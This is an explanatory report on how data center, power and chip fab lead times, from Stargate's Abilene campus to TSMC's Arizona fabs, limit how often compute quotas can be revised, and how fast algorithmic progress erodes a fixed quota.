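# How data center and chip fab lead times limit the revision of compute quotas

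## Compute quotas and the two timescales they must fit

A compute quota caps the AI computing power, or "compute", that a state or firm may own, produce, import or use in a given period. Compute comes from specialised chips in large data centers, and developers use it both to train AI models and to run them. More compute has generally meant more capable models, so a government can try to slow AI development, or influence who carries it out, by limiting compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gave the standard case for this approach. AI chips are physical objects that officials can locate, count and withhold, and very few companies control the key steps in making them, while data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy. The paper also identified progress in algorithms and hardware as a weakness of the approach, and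 recommended that governments review the controlled technologies periodically.

How often to revise a compute quota is hard to settle. Data centers, grid connections and chip fabs (the factories that make chips) take years to build, and their funders want to know which rules will apply when they open. If the quota changes often, an expensive building may become a stranded asset, an investment that loses its use before its cost is recovered. But researchers learn within months to get more out of the same chips, so a quota that stays fixed comes to permit far more than its drafters intended.

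### Hardware limits and use limits

A hardware limit caps chips, chip production or data center capacity, regardless of how the owner uses them. For example, the chip allocations that the US government issued in January 2025 capped how much chip computing power most countries could import.

A use limit restricts what the hardware may be used for. Larsen and Dean proposed one in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (November 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Under their plan, an AI company could use at most 15% of its compute for "capabilities R&D", which covers training more capable models, the experiments behind them and the data they need. The company would log and categorize every workload and publish the split, which an independent auditor would check.

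Hardware limits and use limits affect investors very differently. If a regulator tightens a hardware limit, some chips must sit idle or are never delivered, whereas under a tighter use limit the owner can keep all the chips and sell their time for something else. In Larsen and Dean's illustration, capabilities R&D falls from 64% of a company's compute to 19%, and serving customers rises from 19% to 51%. Use limits are harder to verify, because an inspector has to know what the chips are doing as well as how many there are. Larsen and Dean acknowledge that they have no crisp definition of capabilities work.

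Several laws set compute thresholds rather than quotas. Article 51 of the EU AI Act, which *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) quotes, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP (computer arithmetic operations). A developer may exceed that figure, but the law then treats the model differently. California's AI safety law uses a compute threshold to decide which firms must meet transparency requirements, and a US executive order, since rescinded, required reports on models above 10^26 FLOP, according to the *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report*. Such thresholds go out of date just as quotas do, but changing one does not force any data center to shut down.

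### Review interval, notice period and lead time

How a quota affects an investment depends on three periods. The review interval is the time between scheduled revisions. The notice period runs from the announcement of a new quota to the day it takes effect. The lead time runs from the decision to invest until the asset is operating. A regulator chooses the first two. The lead time depends mostly on construction, the power grid and suppliers, though an investor can shorten it somewhat by choosing a different site or source of power.

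The timeline below uses invented figures: a review every 12 months, 6 months' notice and a 30-month lead time for a data center.

| Month | Regulator | Data center owner |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Quota A is in force | Commits the money |
| 12 | Reviews, announces quota B | Building |
| 18 | Quota B binds | Building |
| 24 | Reviews, announces quota C | Building |
| 30 | Quota C binds | Opens |

The owner decided to build under quota A but opens under quota C, whose size nobody knew until month 24. Reviewing quotas less often would not reliably solve this problem. With a review every 36 months and the same 6 months' notice, an owner who commits in month 30 still learns of a new quota in month 36 and is bound by it from month 42, well before the building is ready in month 60. Always giving 30 months' notice would solve it, because the owner would know at the outset every quota due to take effect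 by opening day, even with annual reviews. But a quota announced in month 12 would then take effect in month 42, based on evidence two and a half years old. Whether that is acceptable depends on how quickly the evidence goes out of date.

### How fast the same compute becomes more capable

The capability value of compute is how capable an AI system developers can produce or run with a given amount of compute at a given date. Researchers usually track it by estimating how much less compute developers need each year to reach the same level of performance. If the requirement falls to a third in a year, the same chips can do what would have taken three times as many a year earlier.

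For some time, the standard estimate was that the compute needed for a given performance fell by a factor of about 3 each year. It came from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends. Based on the performance of 231 language models, Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed halved roughly every 8 months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. Policy papers adopted the estimate. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) used it to show that a model that needed 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips in 2022 would need only about 1,000 two years later. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still relied on a 2024 study for its range of 2× to 6× a year.

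Newer estimates vary much more widely, largely because of their methods. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) places 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one capability scale. It then uses three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with a single recipe at several sizes, to measure how much extra compute raises capability when nothing else changes. It attributes the improvement that compute can't explain to better software. The central estimate for this software progress is 6× a year. The three families taken separately give about 4×, 5× and 20×, and the full range is 1× to 50×, so the central estimate depends heavily on a dozen models.

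*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a December 2025 post by Aaron Scher, estimates algorithmic progress more directly. For each capability level, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model. A weighted average of the slopes gives about 60× a year, so the compute requirement halves every two months. The median slope gives 16×. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* pointed out in February 2026 that lines like these often rest on a handful of models and that some are absurdly steep. It gave a best guess of 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×.

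Research on inference, the running of finished models, gives lower figures. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tracks the falling price of reaching a given benchmark score, using only open models so that changes in profit margins do not distort the trend. After removing the effect of cheaper hardware, it finds a gain of about 3× a year. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, combined one such estimate with three based on training and got 0.92 log points a year, or about 2.5×, with a range of roughly 1.5× to 7.5×.

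These numbers partly measure different things. A fixed cap on training runs loosens in effect as training becomes more efficient. A fixed hardware limit also loosens as inference becomes more efficient, because chip owners run models as well as train them. Distillation complicates the measurement of these gains. A developer can use little compute to train a small model on the outputs of a large one, and the small model then looks very efficient because the count leaves out the compute used for the large one. Epoch AI thinks that better data, including the outputs of larger models, accounts for much of the measured progress. If a quota held everywhere, developers would have fewer large new models to distill, so this source of drift should weaken.

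Algorithmic progress may also depend on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the efficiency gain in language models to two changes: the move to the transformer, the design behind today's models, and a better balance between model size and training data. Both help more as training runs get larger. For a tiny run of 10^16 FLOP, ten years of algorithmic progress may have been worth only 20×, less than the 32× gain from hardware over the same period and far below the 22,000× implied by older literature. If this is right, a cap on the size of training runs would also limit some of the efficiency gains that weaken the cap. The evidence is thin. Epoch AI notes that the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, and the result for modern models is an extrapolation across five orders of magnitude.

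### The yearly chip generation

Nvidia, the dominant seller of AI chips, used to release a new generation about every two years and now aims for a major release every year. Hopper, the generation of the H100, came out in 2022, followed by Blackwell in 2024, Blackwell Ultra in 2025 and Vera Rubin in 2026. Vera Rubin shipments began this summer, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3* described the ramp as the fastest in the company's history. The schedule can slip, though Nvidia insisted in July that its roadmap was intact. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*, noted that the company's chief executive had not addressed rumors that a later rack system, Kyber NVL144, would move from 2027 to 2028.

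Regulators can deal with improving chips more easily than with improving algorithms, because they choose the unit of the quota. A cap on the number of chips allows more computing power with each generation, but regulators can prevent this by setting the cap in H100-equivalents, which express any mix of chips as the number of H100s with the same computing power. The uncertainty then falls on the data center's owner. A building planned in 2026 and opened in 2029 will hold chips that nobody sells yet. If each chip does more work for the same electricity, the owner may reach the cap with part of the building empty.

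### The drift formula

If capability per unit of compute grows by a factor of a each year, a quota left unchanged for T years permits a^T times as much capability as when it was set. The table shows this multiple for the central estimates above.

| Source | a | Six months | One year | Three years | Time to double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | 2.5 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 16 | 9 months |
| *The Price of Progress* | 3 | 1.7 | 3 | 27 | 8 months |
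| Ho and colleagues | 6 | 2.4 | 6 | 216 | 5 months |
| Epoch AI | 10 | 3.2 | 10 | 1,000 | 4 months |
| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* | 60 | 7.7 | 60 | 216,000 | 2 months |

The bottom right of the table is best read as a warning against extrapolating a steep two-year trend. But even at the slowest rate, the effect of a quota doubles in nine months. This growth should be counted from when the regulator sets the quota, so it includes the notice period before the quota takes effect. In the timeline above, quota B is based on evidence from month 12 and applies until quota C replaces it in month 30. At 3× a year, quota B's effect grows about fivefold over those 18 months.

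The formula can also be solved for the cut in quota that would hold capability constant. At 3× a year, the quota has to shrink to a third of its size every year. If the quota limits hardware, an owner who had filled it would have to idle two thirds of their chips within a year of installing them. If it limits use, it could shrink at the same rate while the chips continued to earn money, as long as other work paid well enough. Even a use limit can shrink only so far. In *The Closing Window*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett (2026) argues that as requirements fall, dangerous training runs would eventually fit on clusters too small for anyone to monitor, and that if a single consumer graphics chip were ever enough, governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible.

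A fixed quota can still slow AI progress. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies better hardware (about 1.5× a year), more spending on it (about 2.5×) and better algorithms to get growth of roughly 10× a year in effective compute. A quota set in units of computing power stops the growth from hardware and spending, but growth from algorithms continues. Ho and colleagues estimate that with training compute held fixed, capability would still rise by about 0.3 units a year on their scale, compared with 0.55 at the actual frontier. A freeze would therefore cut the pace by a little under half, though their range for the fixed-compute figure, 0.1 to 0.5, allows for a much larger or much smaller effect.

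The formula also holds a constant, but a may change. Ho and colleagues found that frontier capabilities improved almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. Tadepalli modelled what happens when AI systems do a growing share of AI research while compute and human staff stay fixed, which is close to what a binding hardware limit would cause. In 49% of the simulations, progress accelerated and kept accelerating. Tadepalli warns against reading that share as a probability, and the model leaves out any shortage of compute for experiments or training, which a quota would make worse. Still, a regulator who set a long review interval based on past rates would be assuming that no such acceleration will occur.

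### Policy in December 2026

No international compute quota is in force. This year's debate has been about "pacing", a word that spread in July, when more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses it to mean moderating when AI systems above a given capability level are developed. Others use it more loosely, and *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) complained in November that nobody knows what it would mean in practice.

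The most prominent plans focus on overseeing developers. In September, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower capability gains in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), and at the end of November he outlined legislation. The five principles in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) are risk assessment, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and pacing the frontier. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. The speed limit is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days in the proposed law and 14 days in the version Anthropic has adopted for itself, according to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026). Anthropic is also delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks.

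Amodei's plan addresses compute mainly through trade. In his September essay, he wanted the United States to maintain export controls while it sought coordination with China. In his November essay, he backs three bills, which Mowshowitz (2026) lists in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* as Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. Proposals to ration compute inside AI companies come from outside the industry. IFP, a US think tank, suggested in August that once automated AI research passes a set danger threshold, policy should reward companies for moving compute and staff to other work. Larsen and Dean's 15% cap goes further because it would apply from January 2027 regardless of any threshold. They estimate that the cap would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year, which they think is most likely too little to prevent an AI takeover. They want governments to use that year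 to set up a more durable regime.

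## Stargate's Abilene campus and its power supply

The Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, is among the best documented of the very large AI data centers. It is part of Stargate, a joint plan by OpenAI, Oracle and the investor SoftBank to build 10 gigawatts (GW) of data centers. One gigawatt can power about a million US homes. Four companies depend on the campus. Lancium, an energy company, owns the land and built the substations. Crusoe, a developer, puts up the buildings with outside investors. Oracle leases the buildings and fills them with its own chips, and OpenAI uses the computing power.

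### From site approval to full operation

Lancium picked the site before the AI boom. In December 2021 the city and county approved an 800-acre campus for bitcoin mining and other energy-intensive computing, according to the Development Corporation of Abilene's *Taylor County and City of Abilene Announce Historic Partnership with Lancium* (2021). The campus would start at 200 megawatts (MW) and could grow past 1 GW. The site attracted Lancium because of the existing power lines, which Texas had built about a decade earlier to carry wind power from the west of the state to Dallas, Austin and Houston. Lancium's chief executive said in S&P Global's *Data center growth in Texas often comes with generation* (2025) that the idea was for the same lines to also supply a large customer along the way.

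The construction dates below come mostly from Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, which draws on satellite images, regulatory filings and company statements. Cleanview's *Stargate Abilene* gives the dates for the gas plant. The law firm Paul Hastings (2024), which advised Crusoe, announced the first financing.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2021 | City and county approve the site |
| 2022 | Lancium builds a 200 MW substation |
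| May 2024 | Land clearing starts for buildings 1 and 2 |
| October 2024 | Investors form a $3.4 billion venture for buildings 1 and 2 |
| December 2024 | First shell complete; Crusoe orders ten gas turbines |
| January 2025 | Crusoe applies for an air permit for the gas plant |
| March 2025 | Work starts on buildings 3 to 8 |
| June 2025 | First chips arrive |
| September 2025 | Building 1 fully operational |
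| December 2025 | Building 2 fully operational |
| January 2026 | Crusoe finishes 360 MW of gas generation |
| May 2026 | Buildings 3 and 4 operational (estimate) |
| September 2026 | Oracle confirms delivery of six buildings |
| November 2026 | Buildings 7 and 8 operational (estimate) |

Building 1 took 16 months from land clearing to full operation, and the whole campus took about 29. Crusoe (2025) had planned to switch on the first two buildings in the first half of 2025 and finish the other six by mid-2026, so each phase ended roughly four to six months late. The final date is uncertain because Oracle gave no date for the last two buildings in September, and Epoch AI estimated it by extrapolating from the pace of building 3. Building 1 took almost four years from the 2021 approval, and the campus took almost five.

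Crusoe could build so quickly because the slowest steps were already finished or ran alongside construction. The first substation was large enough for buildings 1 and 2. The local utility and ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid, had approved the full 1,200 MW by March 2025, when work on the other six buildings began, according to Lancium's *765 kV* (2025), a presentation filed with state regulators. By then, Lancium was also building a second substation, with a capacity of 1 GW, according to an announcement by the Development Corporation of Abilene (2025). Crusoe ordered turbines the month it finished the first building's shell, and chips started to arrive three months before building 1 was fully running.

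### Lead times across the industry

Most developers don't start with a substation in place. Time to power is the wait between requesting a grid connection and the utility being able to deliver the contracted electricity. According to Lovely (2026), in *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?*, it was 12 to 18 months in 2022 and is now four years or more. Lovely gives four years as the US average and credits the figure to JLL, a property firm, but JLL's *2026 Global Data Center Market Outlook* gives the average of more than four years for "primary data center markets", where demand for connections is heaviest. Area Development's *2026 Data Center Outlook* reports that CBRE, another property firm, estimates two to four years in core markets. In Northern Virginia, the world's largest data center market, a 100 MW connection takes seven years on average.

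Developers can do much of the other work while they wait. The table's build times come from Lovely and from Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays*, and its equipment figures come from a second-quarter 2025 survey described in Wood Mackenzie's *Mind the gap*.

| Stage | Lead time | What can run at the same time |
|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | 2 to 7 years, depending on the place | All the other stages |
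| Building | 12 to 24 months | Grid connection, equipment orders, chip orders |
| Large power transformers | 128 weeks on average | Grid connection, building |
| Transformers for power plants | 143 weeks on average | Grid connection, building |
| Switchgear | 44 weeks on average | Building |

The average wait for a large transformer is 128 weeks, or nearly two and a half years, which is longer than it takes to construct the building it supplies. A developer would need to order one roughly 6 to 18 months before breaking ground to have it ready for opening day. The average had fallen by 10 weeks in a quarter, but in May pv magazine (2026) cited analysts at the consultancy PwC who put the longest waits, for high-capacity units, at up to four years.

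Building while waiting for a grid connection saves time, but the developer can end up with a finished building and no electricity. Lovely therefore advises contractors to confirm a signed power commitment and a delivery date before construction. Ordering materials early doesn't always prevent delays either. According to Facilities Management Advisor, JLL found that developers ordered materials up to 24 months in advance, yet more than half of projects in 2025 had construction delays of three months or more.

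Gas turbines also have a backlog. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) describes lead times of several years and quotes a permit application for a campus in New Mexico that left the choice of turbine open "depending on availability for purchase". Smaller turbines have been easier to get. Crusoe built its first 360 MW at Abilene in 13 months using small turbines, some derived from aircraft engines. In March 2025, Lancium expected several gigawatts of simple turbines to be available in 2026 and 2027, and much larger volumes from 2028.

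Contracts for power last much longer than any of these stages. Lancium told the Texas regulators that data center customers could sign 15-year agreements to buy electricity, which would help new power plants get financing. Contracts for buildings that come with power can be just as long. Harper's *ERCOT approves 830 MW expansion at Galaxy's Helios site* (2026) reports that CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, has agreed to pay $15 billion over 15 years for 800 MW at Helios, another Texas site. That averages $1.25 million per megawatt each year. A quota revised annually could change 15 times during one such contract.

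### Does power hold up every project?

Lovely cites an industry report that calls power delivery, rather than construction, the bottleneck. That fits Northern Virginia but not every site. Abilene ran late even though the grid operator had approved its full supply. In New Jersey, the developer DataOne planned in March 2025 to deliver a first 50 MW for the AI cloud company Nebius in four months. Knuhtsen and colleagues found that late suppliers added two months, and that fitting the cooling and electrical equipment then took far longer than putting up the shell. The full 50 MW took 10 or 11 months, which they still consider very fast. The developer Core Scientific blamed delays at a campus in Denton, Texas, on permits, weather, construction problems, and design changes made after Nvidia altered its GB200 system. Power often determines where and when a developer can start, but a project with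 power can still open late because of ordinary construction problems.

The number of late projects is disputed. Sightline Climate, a data firm, estimated this year that up to half of the data center projects due worldwide in 2026 could face delays. Axios reported that up to 11 GW of the planned capacity showed no sign of construction. Data centers typically take 12 to 18 months to build, so those projects could open on time only if work sped up dramatically. More than a quarter of the 110 projects due in 2025 also fell behind schedule.

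Press coverage turned this into a claim that half of US capacity for 2026 was delayed or cancelled. Knuhtsen and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis rejected that claim in June. The claim relied on a Sightline estimate that only about 5 of the 12 GW due in the United States were under construction. Using satellite images, SemiAnalysis found more than 5 GW under construction at sites that just two large cloud companies were building for themselves. Over the previous six months, its forecast of capacity at the end of 2026 had changed by about 1% for sites that the largest cloud companies build themselves and by less than 5% for sites that other firms build and lease out.

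SemiAnalysis sells the forecasts it was defending, so its claims call for some caution. But it and Sightline disagree less than the headlines suggested. Sightline had counted only nine cancellations, and both firms found that construction had not started on most of the doubtful projects. SemiAnalysis thinks those projects were never realistic for 2026, because a project can take more than four years from land purchase to delivery.

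This matters for grandfathering, which exempts existing or already committed assets from a new limit. In April 2026, ERCOT was assessing requests to connect more than 410 GW of large customers, nearly five times Texas's record demand. Data centers made up over 87% of the requests, and SemiAnalysis considers 311 GW of data center demand to be phantom. If a compute quota exempted every project in that queue, most of the exempt capacity would never be built, and developers would have a reason to file more requests. Texas has started to filter requests through a state law, Senate Bill 6, which requires evidence of site control, a study fee of at least $100,000 and acceptance of mandatory power cuts. Speculative requests have slowed. A compute regulator could use similar tests, such as signed connection agreements and equipment orders, to decide which projects count as committed.

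### On-site gas and other shortcuts

A developer who can't wait for the grid can generate electricity on site. Crusoe combined on-site gas generation with grid power at Abilene, where the gas plant may have let OpenAI start large training runs before the full grid supply was ready. Cleanview expects the turbines to become a backup later. Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI) also used gas to get its Colossus campus in Memphis running quickly, and it faces a lawsuit over the turbines, according to *Anthropic buys $3.4bn of gas generators for its data centres, FT reports* (Stan, 2026). Epoch AI estimates that Colossus now has 670,000 AI chips and 1.29 GW of power for its computing equipment, as reported in *Musk and Colossus* (Heffernan, 2026). The comparable power figure for Abilene is 824 MW.

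Anthropic shortened its wait for generators by taking over another company's earlier orders. In late September it agreed to pay $3.4 billion for 1.7 GW of gas generators that OnePWR Solutions, a Texas supplier, had ordered from Caterpillar about two years earlier. OnePWR needed money to complete the purchase. Stan writes that Anthropic had first planned to buy electricity from OnePWR, but instead took over the orders and the installation work. The generators should become available within the next two years, according to Hong (2026), in *Anthropic inks $3.4 billion deal for gas-powered data centers*. The total wait from the original order would then be about two to four years, as long as many grid connections take.

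On-site gas can also become the bottleneck. Project Jupiter, a 2.45 GW Stargate campus under construction in New Mexico, depends entirely on on-site gas generation. Knuhtsen and colleagues traced its delays through official filings. The first plan split the turbines between two plants, each just below the emissions level that would have required a stricter permit. State officials found both plants too close to that level for their emissions caps to be enforceable. In April 2026 Oracle withdrew the turbine applications and switched to fuel cells, which emit much less. But the fuel cells needed gas from the same new pipeline, which was due in August. The state had already refused the pipeline a route across state land, and in May federal regulators opened a full review.

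SemiAnalysis now expects first power in 2029. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* gives a more optimistic projection of 5.1 million H100-equivalents on the site by the end of 2028. Oracle says the project remains on schedule, but in September it sent the developer a force majeure notice, invoking a clause that excuses a party from its obligations because of events outside its control. Wheatley (2026) explains in *Oracle issues 'force majeure' notice to developer of New Mexico data center* that Oracle still wants to be the main tenant but hopes to delay its scheduled payments if the campus misses its 2028 opening date. So a tenant may owe money for a building that has no power. Companies signing such contracts would also want to settle in advance whether a new compute quota counts as an event outside their control.

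On-site generation can also change which rules apply to a project. In June, Texas replaced its separate study of each large connection request with a one-time joint assessment (Wilson, Forbush and Grostefon, *ERCOT Approves Implementing New Batch Zero Process for Large Load Interconnections*, 2026). According to The Energy Mag's *Texas Regulators Approve ERCOT Batch Process for AI Data Center Power Requests* (2026), sites that generate some of their own electricity may get different treatment, and sites with no grid connection generally fall outside the process. A compute regulator who relied on grid records to find data centers could therefore miss sites that generate their own power from gas.

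The rules changed again within two months. On August 3, the governor of Texas halted grid approvals for data centers until the state had audited them (Cobler, 2026, *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*). The order could delay about 300 large data centers but doesn't cover many other projects, according to KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026). Crusoe published a statement supporting the audits. Developers whose sites already have power lose little from such a halt and may gain, because powered sites become scarcer.

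### When cancelling becomes expensive

A project waiting for a grid connection is fairly cheap to abandon, because its developer has paid for studies and control of some land but may not have ordered equipment or hired builders. Ordering equipment makes the project more expensive to abandon, though another company may take over the orders. Anthropic's deal works out at $2 billion per gigawatt for the generators and related work, and OnePWR found a buyer when it ran short of money. A general limit on compute would make such a sale harder, since demand for generators would fall just as many owners tried to sell.

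Construction is much harder to reverse. At Abilene, the first large commitment that depended on AI was the $3.4 billion venture of October 2024. Converge Digest's *1.2GW AI Campus in Abilene Moves to Phase Two* reports that by March 2025 the investors had moved on to the second phase of a $15 billion venture for all eight buildings, or a little under $2 billion per building. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of each building in operation at $3.9 billion, and chips presumably account for most of the difference.

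A company can delay part of this commitment by ordering the chips later. In the registration statement for its stock market listing, Anthropic describes leasing chips separately from the data centers that house them. This lets it secure the buildings early, because they take longer and cost less, and put off the larger spending on chips until it knows what it needs. If a regulator tightened a hardware limit in the meantime, the company could order fewer chips, but it would still owe for the buildings.

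A quota's notice period can be shorter than the whole project. At Abilene, building 1 opened 11 months after the first financing, and the estimated opening of the final two buildings came about 20 months after work started on the last six. Twenty months' notice would therefore have covered construction, even though the site took almost five years to develop. With algorithms improving at 3× a year, a quota's effect grows about sixfold in 20 months, compared with 81-fold over four years. But this notice would not cover equipment that developers order well before construction, and it would protect the owner only until opening day, leaving a 15-year lease exposed to every later revision.

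Some of the investment would keep its value under a tighter quota, because land and grid connections can outlast the chips and the first tenant's plans. Galaxy Digital bought Helios, then a bitcoin mine, for about $65 million in 2022 and is now converting it to AI for CoreWeave. Microsoft later took over an expansion that OpenAI and Oracle had planned next to the Abilene campus, according to Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion*. But these sites kept their value because someone else wanted to use them for AI. A hardware limit on every company would weaken that demand. Factories and other large electricity users might still want the grid connection, but fewer would want a building designed for liquid-cooled AI chips.

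Better chips would leave even more of a site's power unused. Epoch AI expects the Microsoft site to have 1.48 million H100-equivalents on 672 MW by the end of 2027, while the first campus has 1.02 million on 824 MW. Each megawatt at the newer site would therefore support about 1.8 times as much computing power. If a quota limited the newer site to the first campus's computing power, about 210 of its 672 MW would go unused.

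## TSMC's chip fabs in Arizona

Most of the chips in AI data centers come from Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes chips that Nvidia, AMD, Apple and others design. Taiwan has more than 90% of the world's capacity for the most advanced chips, according to *TSMC Overseas Fabs* (Patel, Lee and Koch, 2025). In 2020, at the urging of the US government, TSMC chose Phoenix, Arizona, for its first advanced fab in the United States. It initially committed $12 billion (Faisal, 2026, *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Arizona Fab*) and now plans to spend $265 billion there.

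A government could limit compute by capping the number of AI chips that fabs make each year, and the draft treaty discussed below has a clause on yearly chip production. Such a cap would apply to fabs, which are among the slowest and most expensive investments in the supply chain.

### Opening dates of the first three fabs

The first fab's dates come from Patel and colleagues and from TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). The tool dates for the other two fabs come from Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026). Tools are the machines that make the chips.

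| | First fab | Second fab | Third fab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | Decision in 2020 | Building complete by January 2026 | Construction under way by January 2026 |
| First tools | December 2022 | Last quarter of 2026 | September 2027 |
| Volume production, earlier plan | | 2028 | Before 2030 |
| Volume production, latest | Last quarter of 2024 | Third quarter of 2027 (planned) | 2028 or 2029 (estimate) |

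The first fab took roughly four to five years from the decision to volume production, and about two of those years came after the first tools arrived. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to reportedly speed up fab building in the US* attributes the slow start to labor problems, rising costs and cultural barriers. According to McKinsey's *Semiconductor fabs*, nobody had built fabs on a large scale in the United States for more than 20 years, so few builders knew how. Electrical and plumbing systems often came late even when the owner had ordered them well in advance.

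TSMC has brought the second fab forward twice. In January it moved volume production from 2028 to the second half of 2027 because American customers wanted chips sooner, according to Focus Taiwan (2026). In October it settled on the third quarter, as Zhang (张) reported in *台积电法说会*, a Chinese account of that month's earnings call. The gap between first tools and volume production should therefore be less than a year, compared with two years at the first fab. Both fabs use processes TSMC had already run in Taiwan for years, so the shorter gap probably comes from experience in Arizona.

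TSMC earlier planned for its third fab to make 2-nanometer (nm) chips before the end of the decade, according to SemiWiki's *World's top chipmaker plans to secure land in Arizona beyond $165bn investment*. (Chipmakers name process generations in nanometers, with smaller numbers for newer ones.) If tools arrive in September 2027, volume production would start in 2028 at the second fab's pace and in late 2029 at the first fab's pace. TSMC broke ground on a fifth fab on December 4, but that fab has no public production date, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026).

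### From permit to full output

A fab project starts with design and permits. Builders then put up the shell (the foundation, steel frame and outer walls). Next they install the cleanroom, where filtered air keeps dust off the chips, along with the power, water and gas systems. A typical fab has about 2,000 tools, each with around 50 connections to these systems, so crews have to make about 100,000 connections.

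Once the tools work, engineers qualify the process by running trial wafers, the silicon discs on which chips are made. They adjust the tools until the yield, the share of chips that work, is high enough. In October 2024, the head of TSMC Arizona reported early yields about four percentage points higher than at comparable fabs in Taiwan. Patel and colleagues point out that Taiwan had already perfected the process and that Arizona was mostly making small chips for AMD and Apple, of about 100 square millimeters. Nvidia's largest AI chips, then made in Taiwan, cover close to 800 square millimeters, so a single defect ruins far more silicon. The Arizona result is so far weak evidence of how quickly a new fab could make large AI chips. After qualification, the owner adds tools and wafers until the fab reaches full output.

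Exyte, an engineering company that builds fabs, estimates that building one takes about 19 months in Taiwan and 38 in the United States, according to Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much*. It attributes the difference to slower permits and to American crews not working around the clock. These totals assume the shortest permit times and stop when construction ends. The last column below uses the full range of permit times and adds the 12 to 24 months that TSMC allows for ramping up a new fab.

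| Place | Permits and design | Construction | Exyte's total | Months to full output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 14 to 20 | 24 | 38 | 50 to 68 |
| Europe | 10 to 18 | 24 | 34 | 46 to 66 |
| Singapore and Malaysia | 7 to 15 | 16 | 23 | 35 to 55 |
| Taiwan | 6 to 13 | 13 | 19 | 31 to 50 |

Fabs everywhere need time to ramp up, so the American disadvantage is smaller in relative terms than Exyte's totals suggest. It may also be shrinking. TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Eyes 2H27 3nm Mass Production at Arizona Fab 2* (2026) cites a Taiwanese press report that TSMC's construction time in the United States has fallen from about three years to one and a half to two years.

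TSMC's own figures are similar. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said on the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to ramp up, or three to five years in total.

### Machines, packaging and memory

A fab also depends on suppliers with long lead times. Lithography machines print the circuit patterns on the wafer, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced type, which uses extreme ultraviolet light. ASML and other toolmakers have backlogs worth billions of dollars, and Tom's Hardware reports that they would have to expand their own factories before they could deliver much faster. On the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), an analyst mentioned that ASML had just announced more capacity for these machines for 2028, about two years ahead.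 TSMC's finance chief had said earlier on the call that the company prepares with toolmakers well in advance and expects no bottleneck to its expansion plans.

Capacity is tighter for advanced packaging, the step that joins an AI chip's processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) so that data can move between them quickly. Wei said in July that TSMC's shortage of packaging capacity was limiting customers' growth. TSMC is building a pilot line for a newer packaging method but expects production only a couple of years later. In January it was still applying for permits for its first packaging plant in Arizona.

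HBM comes from memory companies, which need their own fabs to make more of it. HBM also takes up some of TSMC's capacity, because the chip at the bottom of each stack can use the same 3 nm process as phone and AI processors.

The scarcest of these parts limits the number of finished AI chips. A regulator's cap set above what packaging plants could handle would have no effect at first. The same cap might start to bind when a new packaging plant opened.

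### How much is already committed

In January, TSMC said it now works with customers on their plans at least two to three years in advance. In July, it said that developing a technology and product, preparing the capacity and reaching high volume takes more than five years. It gave a figure of five to seven years for A14, the process that follows 2 nm. Wei expects demand to stay strong until 2029 or 2030, possibly with a dip along the way.

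According to TrendForce, Taiwanese newspapers reported in March that customers had gradually booked TSMC's next three Arizona fabs and probably a fourth. TSMC has not published the contracts, so it is unclear whether these customers must pay if they cancel. Wei is wary of customers' forecasts, and joked in July that every customer tells the truth but all the truths together are not true. TSMC therefore checks the progress of its customers' data centers to make sure its chips will not sit in storage.

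Much of the $265 billion investment is still flexible. When TSMC added the latest $100 billion in July, two analysts asked for a timetable. Wei said the company had a plan but no firm schedule, because timing depended on the market and customers. A quota that exempted all announced investment would therefore protect fabs that TSMC has not promised to build by any date. Tool orders and construction contracts would be better evidence of commitment, as equipment orders are for data centers.

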